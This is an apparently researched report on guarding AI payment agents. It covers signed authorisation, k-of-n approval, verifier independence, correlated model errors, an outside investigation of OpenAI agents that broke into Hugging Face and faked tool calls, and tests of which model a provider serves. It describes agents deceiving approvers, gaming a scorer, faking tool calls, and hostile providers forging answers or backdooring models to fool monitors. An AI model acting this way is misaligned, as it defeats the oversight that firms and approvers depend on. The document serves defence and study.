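Three recent designs each cover a different part of this path. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) lets an agent propose a financial action, but only separate control software can execute it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) has independent institutions sign the facts an action depends on, much as a pharmacist relies on a licensing body and a patient record. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) requires a signed certificate for each risky change to computer infrastructure.

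| Design | Parties | What the signatures cover | Tests and results | Still assumed honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Agent; control software; execution adapter; people who set mandates and approve exceptions | Hash of the action; agent; references to the mandate and approval; policy version; payment route; expiry; single-use number | 48 fixed cases. Of 36 attacks, 36 succeeded with direct access, 20 with checks in the agent's own software and 0 with the design. All 8 legitimate actions went through | Control software, its keys and the adapter |
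| Salfeld-Nebgen | Agent, which collects evidence; independent sources; a hub that decides | Source's name; identifier of the request; expiry; the fact itself | Working prototype, with a software release and a prescription as examples; no measured attacks | Every source and its key; the hub |
| He and Yu | Agent; "airlock" that admits actions; automated validators; human approvers; broker that executes | Approver signs the action and a hash of the evidence. Certificate adds validators' votes, executing identity, validity period, and policy and revocation versions | 500 actions, each submitted five times. 0.4% unsafe admissions; 96.8% agreement with experts on the level of review | Airlock, policy engine, ledger, revocation service, broker and their keys |

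The 20 attacks that succeeded against checks in the agent's own software show why the executor must check last. Eight changed the recipient or payment route after the check, and four reused an authorisation. The rest relied on an outdated policy or injected instructions. Gong and colleagues used no live model and note that exact zeros are expected when a check is mandatory. They did not test a compromised control plane, stolen keys or collusion. Their token also contains only a reference to the human approval, so the adapter has to rely on the control software for confirmation that the director agreed. The invented firm would do better to give its executor the director's actual signature.

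The certificate from He and Yu includes the approvers' signatures. Each signature also covers a hash of the evidence, so nobody can reuse the approval after the evidence has changed. Just before execution, the broker checks whether the live state still matches that evidence. If someone changed the supplier's account again after the director signed, a check like this should stop the payment.

Two weaknesses matter for payments. The approver's console is outside the design's trusted components, but a false display could lead her to sign the wrong action. He and Yu also list no single-use number among the fields and broker checks, so a payment system would need to add one to prevent duplicate payments within the validity period. They ran their tests on one workstation with simulated targets, and the 0.4% of unsafe admissions shows that a valid certificate can authorise a bad action.

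Salfeld-Nebgen comes closest to the second step of the invoice example. The purchasing system could sign the order, the warehouse the delivery record, and the clerk the result of her call. The hub checks each signature, then whether the fact belongs to this request, and then whether it has expired or any required fact is missing, before applying the rules. The agent can carry the evidence but cannot forge it. A source can still sign something false, and a true fact can become outdated before it expires. The request identifier is only a label, so the firm should have each source sign the details too, including the account number the supplier confirmed.

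### Approval by k of n signers

A thief who steals the director's device and can unlock it can approve any payment, and if the director loses the device, nobody can approve one. The firm can reduce both risks by naming n signers and requiring any k of them to approve each payment. If any 2 of 3 signers must approve, a thief with one key cannot approve a payment, and the firm can still pay if one key is lost.

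Suppose that an attacker gains the use of each key with probability p, that each signer is unavailable with probability q, and that all these events are independent. Then

P(forgery) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n;

P(no valid approval) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. The table uses invented values, p = 1% and q = 5%.

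| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance that too few can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Requiring a second signer makes forgery much harder but nearly doubles the chance of a blocked payment. The 2-of-3 arrangement makes both forgery and blocked payments less likely than with a single signer, but it requires a third device and a second person's time. Two failures can still block payments. If a thief takes one key and the firm cancels it, losing another leaves only one valid signer until the firm registers a replacement.

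These figures are too optimistic if the keys share a weakness. One malicious update may compromise three approval apps from the same supplier, and at LiteLLM a single stolen token defeated a two-person rule. The list of signers and the number required also need protection, because an attacker who can change "2 of 3" to "1 of 3" needs only one key. Gong and colleagues suggest requiring more signatures and a waiting period for any large increase in an agent's authority, and the firm could apply the same rule to changes to the signers.

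More signers also do little against a shared mistake. If all three see the same false confirmation of the supplier's account, all three may sign. It would help if one of them phoned the supplier instead of relying on the clerk's note.

### People who approve whatever they see

A serious objection to these designs is that a persuasive model can get people to approve almost anything. Every signature would then be genuine, but the payment would still be wrong. None of the designs removes this risk. He and Yu list careless approval among the remaining risks, and Gong and colleagues note that a set of signatures does not prove that the signers understood what they signed.

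Showing approvers the real action instead of the agent's account of it should help. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated approvers, replaying 609 combinations of task and attack in which the agent lied about what it was doing. When the approver compared what it saw with the original task, 54% of attacks succeeded with the agent's description and 3% with a card produced by trusted software. But when the approver believed the agent's explanation wherever it appeared, the trusted card made no difference, because it still included the explanation. Removing the explanation cut the success rate from 54% to 5%.

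The simplest remedy is therefore to keep the model's text off the approval screen. The screen should also show every field that matters. In another test with a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only payee and amount, and 6% when it showed the full card.

In another test, 15 language models acted as automatic approvers. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test used placeholder text that looked suspicious. These results support using trusted displays but do not measure how people behave.

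Even with a clear screen, the agent can persuade the director beforehand, for example by telling her in a chat that it has already checked the supplier's new account. The clerk's phone call protects against this only if the director relies on the clerk's signed result rather than the agent's claim.

Too many requests can also wear people down. In the simulations, a flood of requests always got an approval when the system set no limits. With ASU's limits, which include one pending request per session and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The firm could treat repeated requests as a possible attack and have someone other than the director review them.

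Fewer requests would leave the approver more time for each one. In tests by He and Yu, sending only the riskier actions to people cut the number of human approvals by 68.2% compared with asking about every action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes another option, in which the approver signs a mandate once. The mandate lists the agent's key, the permitted actions and services, an expiry date and the actions that still need fresh approval. Later records show whether an action fell within the mandate or a person specifically approved it, and specifically approved actions carry their own signatures.

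A careless signature on a mandate can do more damage than one on a single payment. When Kodathala and colleagues let approvers allow similar actions in future, one attack succeeded against a simulated careless approver 70% of the time, up from 30%. The firm might reasonably use a mandate for routine payments to established accounts, but it should require fresh approval for the first payment to any new account, including the $40,000 payment to the supplier.

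## Choosing a verifier that does not fail with the provider

In the invented firm's strongest arrangement, the bank pays only when both the action gate and a separately administered verifier have signed. The verifier's signature is useful only if an attacker who takes over the provider can't also control the verifier. A seller may call its verifier independent just because the contract names a different company. The firm can test that claim by asking about each thing the provider and the verifier might share.

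### Eight questions about separation

Suppose the firm is considering two verifiers. Its internal audit department could run a program of fixed rules on its own server, or the firm could buy a service in which a language model judges each payment. In the table, "yes" means the verifier shares something with the provider. The answers are illustrative.

| Question | Own rule checker | Bought-in service |
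|---|---|---|
| Administrators: can anyone who administers the provider's systems also administer the verifier? | No | No |
| Credentials: does any key, token or password work at both? | No | No |
| Identity service: do staff of both sign in through the same company? | No | Yes |
| Host: do both run on the same cloud company's machines? | No | Yes |
| Update channel: can the provider, or a supplier they share, put software on the verifier? | No | Yes, through the provider's client library |
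| Model lineage: does the verifier use a model that the provider trained or serves, or one derived from it? | No, it uses no model | Yes |
| Evidence: do the verifier's facts come from the provider? | No, from purchase orders and the gate | Yes, from the agent's log |
| Paymaster: does the provider pay for the check or decide what it covers? | No | No |

If the verifier shares even one of administrators, credentials, sign-in, hosting or updates with the system it checks, an attacker may gain control of both in one step. If they share evidence and that evidence is false, the verifier can work perfectly and still approve a false payment. A provider that serves the verifier's model can dictate its verdicts. If the verifier's model is only derived from one of the provider's, the two models probably share blind spots and possibly a backdoor. A provider that pays for a check can't necessarily break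 into it, but it can narrow or end it.

The firm should count "we don't know" as a yes. It should also base each no on evidence other than the provider's word, such as the verifier's list of administrators or a record of its network connections.

Software engineers have long used a shorter list. In its standard 1012, IEEE (1986), a professional body for engineers, set out how to plan verification and validation, which check whether software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The edition from IEEE (2005) includes an annex defining independent verification, and the current one, from IEEE (2025), also covers hardware and whole systems. *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page, gives the usual summary: the checking organisation must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. In practice:

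- technical independence means that the checkers analyse the problem themselves, with their own people and tools;
- managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and report it without the developer's permission;
- financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

The questions about model lineage, evidence and who pays the verifier largely overlap with the older list. That list does not mention shared passwords or update channels, probably because its main purpose is to avoid a developer's bias rather than to guard against an intruder who takes over both the developer and the verifier.

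### Another company's checker, the same model

The bought-in service might put the details of the firm's proposed payment into a prompt and send it, perhaps through a router, to the same model provider that runs the firm's agent. When the model answers "approve", the service signs that answer with its own key. The signature is genuine and the company behind the service may be honest, but a hostile provider would have both proposed the payment and approved it.

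The firm can check whether a verifier depends on the model provider by asking the seller for a list of its subcontractors and a demonstration with all connections to the provider blocked. If the service stops working, it depends on the provider. But it may keep working by reaching the same model through a reseller, so it is better to block every connection except those the seller has declared.

Brand names are a poor guide to lineage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Two Meta models with a known family relationship agreed 97% of the time. A firm that used either the Google or the Writer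 model to check the other would have gained almost nothing, though the 99.87% figure doesn't prove that the two have a common origin.

A checker's model can also change without notice. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used several models to judge agents' actions and requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in each response naming the model that served it. A hostile provider could falsify that field, so a firm that relies on a particular model needs technical proof of which model ran.

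### What one shared cause does to three checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same bad payment with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a forged delivery record that all three consult. The shared cause defeats all of them for 2% of bad payments, and each check misses another 8% for reasons of its own. The joint miss rate is then

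0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or about 2%.

This is twenty times as high, although each check is as accurate as before. For n checks that each miss a share p, with a fraction β of those misses due to the shared cause, the joint miss rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. The table uses p = 10%.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Three checks | Five checks |
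|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If β is 20%, two additional checks reduce the joint miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Reducing β to 5% cuts that rate by more than two thirds without adding any checks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that majority votes have the same limit. When a shared shock causes the correlation, no number of voters can push the failure rate below ρε, where ρ is the correlation and ε is each voter's failure rate. But a measured correlation alone does not determine this floor. Under the paper's more general formula, voters that each fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.2 could have a floor anywhere from zero to about 10%, depending on how their failures cluster.

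Some published claims about redundancy need checking against their own formulas. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the failure rate as ρp plus (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between agents and p is each agent's error rate. It states that 11 agents with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still reach Six Sigma reliability (conventionally 3.4 failures per million). At that correlation, the formula gives a failure rate of about 5%. Reaching the target would require a correlation below 0.00007.

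All of these calculations cover only unintentional mistakes. If one compromised provider serves all three checks, it can make them all approve any payment it chooses, and the joint miss rate for that payment can be 100%. The 10% that the firm measured when the provider was honest does not apply in this case.

Testing also can't easily show that a joint miss rate is very low. To conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, the firm would need to test about 3,000 representative bad payments and find none that all three checks missed. A small test can easily look reassuring. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), two models processed questions about chemical substances. If their failures were independent, about three joint failures would be expected in one set of runs, but none occurred. However, one model's failures all involved a single substance out of seven and the other's involved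 three, so the chance of no overlap by luck alone was 4/7.

### Programs written separately

The idea that separately developed systems fail separately is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea directly. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

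Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

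The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several of them. Some parts of a problem may be hard in ways that lead different people to the same mistake.

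Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. NASA's Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

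According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. But if the invented firm uses the provider's model to write the code for both the gate and the verifier, the two may contain the same mistakes, and a hostile provider could plant the same flaw in both. The question about model lineage should therefore cover who or what wrote the verifier's code, as well as any model the verifier calls.

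### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so shared correct answers did not inflate it. On HELM, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so choosing the best available model as a verifier may make it more likely to share the errors of the agent's model.

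A panel of models can therefore be much smaller than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k equally correlated judges are worth is

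k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is that average correlation. For this panel it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges of this kind the panel had, it could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

People often disagree on these questions, so the human majority is a debatable standard. The comparable figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. People's errors also overlap, though apparently less than the models' errors do.

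*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions about real events. Some of this correlation was unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reason independently.

None of these studies involved payments, and most of the models they tested are now at least a generation old, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to an invoice agent. But the results make it unreasonable to assume, without measuring, that models from different companies are independent.

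### AgentCity and the remedy of several providers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which agents with different owners vote on rules, software enforces the rules, and people settle disputes. Unusually, its adversaries include a compromised model provider that serves a backdoored model. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the system compares their results. If all of them use that provider's model, the correlation ρ between the agents approaches 1. By the formula for effective votes, the number of effective votes then approaches one, however many agents there are.

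The system's guarantees depend on the trust assumption (TA-6) that nobody has adversarially altered the models' weights. Ruan and Zhang propose using models from several providers so that one compromise does not affect all of the reasoning and checking, but they say they have not tested this directly. Their planned experiment includes some runs with a second company's model, but those would test whether the results depend on which honest model is used. The planned disruption adds 15 hostile agents, removes 20 reputable ones and marks one finished piece of work as faulty, but no provider turns hostile. As of the April 2026 version, the planned experiments had produced no results beyond small pilots.

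Using models from separate providers is still a sensible remedy. If three agents do a task with models from three different providers and two must agree, one hostile provider cannot get a false result accepted unless an honest model makes the same mistake. But the system must give each provider only one vote, because a company that serves two of the three agents could otherwise outvote the third. A proper test would have one provider's model start returning answers chosen by the attacker partway through, and count how many false results passed the comparison.

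TA-6 also does not cover a provider that leaves the weights unchanged but forges answers in its serving software. TA-7 is a separate assumption that the two companies whose software scores agents for unusual behaviour fail independently. If one of those companies also serves the agents' models, a single break-in could violate both assumptions. AgentCity's penalties would do little to deter such a break-in, since they fall on an agent's owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

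### Rules, models, people and auditors

The firm can reduce shared failures by combining different kinds of verifier, which see different things and get their evidence from different places.

| Verifier | What it sees | Who supplies its evidence | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every field of each proposed payment, and the records the rules name | The gate, the purchasing system, the warehouse | Anything the rules' writers did not foresee |
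| Second model | The payment, the invoice and whatever else is in the prompt | The firm supplies the facts; the company serving the model supplies the verdict | Cases that other models also misjudge |
| Human reviewer | What the screen shows, plus any call or document she seeks out | Whoever runs the screen, and the people she calls | Details, when she is tired or hurried |
| Outside auditor | Samples of records and interviews, usually after the event | Often the organisation under examination | Anything outside the agreed scope and period |

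Fixed rules, a second model and a human reviewer can each stop a payment. An auditor usually reviews a payment after the money has gone, but can examine whether the other checks worked and whether anyone bypassed them.

Yang offers the most relevant evidence on combining rules with models. He took 560 actions that a gate should block and recorded which ones each check allowed. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and one model missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. Under the same assumption, two models that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1%. They both missed 5.2%, so when one model missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

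A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, yet it caught nothing that a panel of three models had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own but caught a few that the models had missed. The firm should therefore test a new verifier on bad payments that its existing checks allow, because the seller's overall accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of those the verifier would catch.

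Yang's result does not show that rules and models stay independent under attack, because nobody in his study adapted to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from outside their usual domain, and an attacker who knows the rules could do at least as well by choosing actions they don't cover. Both kinds of check also rely on the same description of the action, so a false description could make both fail.

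For the invented firm, fixed rules that compare each payment with the purchase order and delivery record are probably the best first verifier. They use no model and get their facts from systems the provider doesn't run. A second model could refer odd-looking payments to a person, if another company trains and serves it.

### Outside evaluators inside a laboratory

Answering some questions about a provider requires its internal records, so an outside evaluator may have to work on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI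 invited them back twice to fill gaps they had identified.

| Matter | What the investigators had | What rested on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | About 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised | OpenAI made the copy |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning | OpenAI selected them and attested that they were unredacted |
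| The main model involved | No access | OpenAI stated that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access, though they could request data | OpenAI's staff retrieved everything |
| Tools for analysis | About $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI served the model, which had itself taken part in the incident |
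| Publication | Their own report | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

During the visit, the investigators learned things that OpenAI's customers could not have found out themselves. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted the reference solutions. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board.

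They checked for missing records by picking 100 of the board's messages at random and looking for the transcripts in which agents had written them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a good test for accidental gaps, but the messages and transcripts both came from OpenAI, so a provider that wanted to deceive them could in principle have made the two match.

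In this case, the intruders could also have accessed the records. Agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster holding the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from that later break-in. Agents had deliberately faked tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case the researchers found was small and obvious.

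Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They acknowledged that it might also have deceived them. In terms of the eight questions, the investigation shared a model and a source of evidence with the company it was examining.

By the older standard, the investigation was mostly financially independent, since METR took no fee, though it accepted the credits. Managerial independence was weaker, because OpenAI agreed to seven questions in advance and everything else was out of scope, including how far the security breach had gone and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report therefore does not confirm OpenAI's statement that customer data and products were unaffected. The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies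 from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial freedom that the US transport safety board has in accident investigations. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Either proposal would make an investigation more thorough, but a hostile provider that still hosts the model and retrieves the data could falsify what the investigators see.

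An auditor of the invented firm's payments has an easier job, because other organisations hold many of the records. The bank has a record of what it paid, suppliers of what they received, and the warehouse of what arrived. The auditor can ask each directly and compare their answers with the provider's log. This works less well for questions about what happened inside the model, where the provider may hold the only record.

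## Checking which model actually ran

None of the invented firm's three arrangements establishes that the contracted model read every invoice. Several methods produce evidence about whether it did, and they differ mainly in how much help they need from the provider.

The question is the first condition of service integrity from Zhou and colleagues, that the served system S stay within a tolerance of the contracted model M:

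D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for every request x.

The firm sees only one answer per request, and many models could have written it. A test therefore has to compare many answers or obtain evidence about the computation behind a single one. Comparing many answers can check which model ran only on average, not for every request.

### Comparing answers in bulk

A two-sample test estimates whether two batches of data came from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply it to rented models whose weights are public:

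1. Choose prompts that resemble the real task. Their simulations used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the service, with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure how alike the answers are within each batch and between the two.
4. Shuffle the answers between the batches many times and repeat the measurement. Flag the service if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

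The measurement in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are the service's answers to it, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that two answers from the same batch share 12 positions on average, but a reference answer and a service answer share only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both batches came from one model, the mixed pairs would also share about 12 positions and the result would be close to zero.

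In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. The distortions included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Complete model swaps were easier to detect. Even when the test compared characters instead of tokens, which makes it weaker, it detected every swap except those within the Llama family, of which it detected about 75%.

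Gao and colleagues then audited nine companies that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (each one model at one company), 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than a completely different model would have. The test could not show why the answers differed. Each audit cost less than $1. The companies and models have since changed, so these results are not a guide to any current service.

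### Swapping only some of the requests

A cheat who replaces one answer in ten is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, as opposed to substitution on every request. If R is the cheaper model and ρ the share of requests it answers, the customer receives the mixture

S(x) = (1 − ρ)M(x) + ρR(x).

Honest services rarely document the sampling settings and standing instructions they choose. A test that counts every difference these cause as cheating will flag honest companies, while one that tolerates all of them may miss a small ρ.

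*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the two by looking at individual answers. It runs the claimed model over each returned answer and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ².

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (higher when the model gives the token a lower probability), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. Legitimate settings shift the scores of the whole batch, so the test first adjusts a single temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are) until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

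When 10% of 200 requests were diluted, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost under $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues, calibrated to tolerate the same honest configurations, caught no cases of 10% dilution. It used two answers per prompt instead of ten, but a separate check with ten also caught none.

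The new test also misses some substitutions. It caught none of the 10% dilution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the Qwen model, served with default settings from its developer's own platform. When another company served the same older model, the test caught 69% with 200 requests. The researchers built the mixtures themselves, so the results do not show how often real services dilute.

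*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. For a closed model, the firm needs a trusted endpoint for comparison. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) compares text from a suspect reseller with text from such an endpoint, probe by probe, and combines the results into one approximate p-value. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official service as its reference when it audited unofficial resellers. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones on competition mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples examined.

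These comparisons work against a dishonest reseller when the provider is honest. If the provider is compromised, its official endpoint is no longer a trusted reference. The firm can then compare the service's current answers only with answers it saved earlier, which may reveal a change but not whether an attack or an ordinary update caused it.

The tests are also designed to detect cheating that saves money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves out changes in temperature and reasoning effort because they bring a reseller no extra profit, but an attacker might make them anyway. If an attacker alters the answer to one request in 1,000, an audit of 200 random requests has an 82% chance of containing no altered answer, and a single odd answer might not trigger the alarm. A hostile provider could also recognise audit prompts and answer them honestly. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer per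 prompt, so the firm could probably recalibrate the test for its real invoices and avoid special prompts, but a forged proposal to pay a familiar supplier might still look typical.

### Replaying a request

In replay, a verifier runs the declared model on a recorded request and compares the new answer with the original. The same model often gives different answers to identical input, even at temperature zero, when it always picks the most likely next token, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, the chip and the software can all change the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

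*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who led *From Models to Services*) measured how much this matters for nine models from seven providers. The study sent each model 100 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero and calculated the share of character positions at which two answers matched. On average, answers from the same model matched at 54% of positions and answers from different models at 11%. Same-model results varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 matching itself at 98.7% of positions and Kimi K2.5 at only 16.9%. At the best single threshold, the pass rate for same-model pairs was only 57 percentage points higher than for different-model pairs. The study reports 5,400 calls to the models, although its design would require 9,000, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

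The same paper gives a bound on what a clean series of replays shows. Suppose that the served model diverges from the declared one on a share p of requests. It passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

α is the chance that a model whose divergence rate is exactly at the bound would pass all n checks, not the chance that the provider has cheated. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3%. Zhou's table uses the stricter α = 0.01, which gives 4.5% for 100 checks.

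For the invented firm, 100 clean replays could not rule out false readings on 3% of its 1,000 monthly invoices, or about 30 a month. The firm would need about 300,000 clean replays to lower the bound to one invoice in 100,000. The bound also assumes that the checks are a random sample of real requests and that the provider can't tell which requests will be replayed. The firm would meet both conditions by choosing the requests only after the answers have arrived.

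When checking whether two payment proposals match, the firm should compare the supplier number, amount and invoice number exactly, and allow variation only in free text. If an attacker changes four digits of the amount in a 300-character proposal, almost 99% of the characters still match.

A verifier can replay a recorded request without the provider's help if the model's weights are public and someone independent can run them. With a closed model, the verifier has to send the request back to the same provider, which can give the same false answer again. The recorded request also omits any instructions that the provider secretly added. Replaying the request on an independent copy might expose their effect, but the provider could add the same instructions to a replay on its own systems.

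### Evidence attached to each answer

Some methods have the provider send evidence about the computation with every answer. In TOPLOC, which Zhou and colleagues describe, the evidence is a compact hash of selected activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Unlike ordinary digests, these hashes are locality-sensitive, so nearly equal numbers give nearly equal hashes. A verifier with the weights runs the model over the prompt and answer and checks that the hashes agree. The method can detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision while tolerating harmless differences.

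The verifier already has the answer's text, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating the answer again. *API-TAIL* needs a similar pass over each answer, so its two to eight GPU-minutes for 200 answers give a rough idea of how much compute the verifier needs.

A hostile provider could write a false payment proposal itself, run the contracted model over it and send the resulting hashes. These would match the verifier's, because the model's activations for a given text are the same whoever wrote it. A firm should therefore also check that the model was likely to write the answer, for example by replay or with a score like the one in *API-TAIL*.

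Zero-knowledge proofs give stronger evidence without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. For each answer, it then proves mathematically that those weights, applied to the prompt, produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and faking one would require breaking the underlying cryptography. The firm still needs to know that the commitment belongs to the contracted model. The proof also has to cover how the provider chose each token from the model's probabilities, or the provider could still choose the words.

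Producing the proofs is slow. According to Zhou and colleagues, zkLLM handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes less than 15 minutes per proof. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 invoices a month would take 250 hours of proving, even if each invoice needed only one call to the model. They report about two minutes per proof for another system, BAID, with a model of 7 billion parameters. These times might be acceptable for payments that can wait, but leading commercial models are probably far larger.

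A proof that takes much less computation may also establish much less. Zhou's paper includes one that takes 174 milliseconds for an answer of about 1,000 characters. It shows that two hidden texts match closely enough, but not that the declared model wrote either of them, so the firm would have to trust whoever ran the replay.

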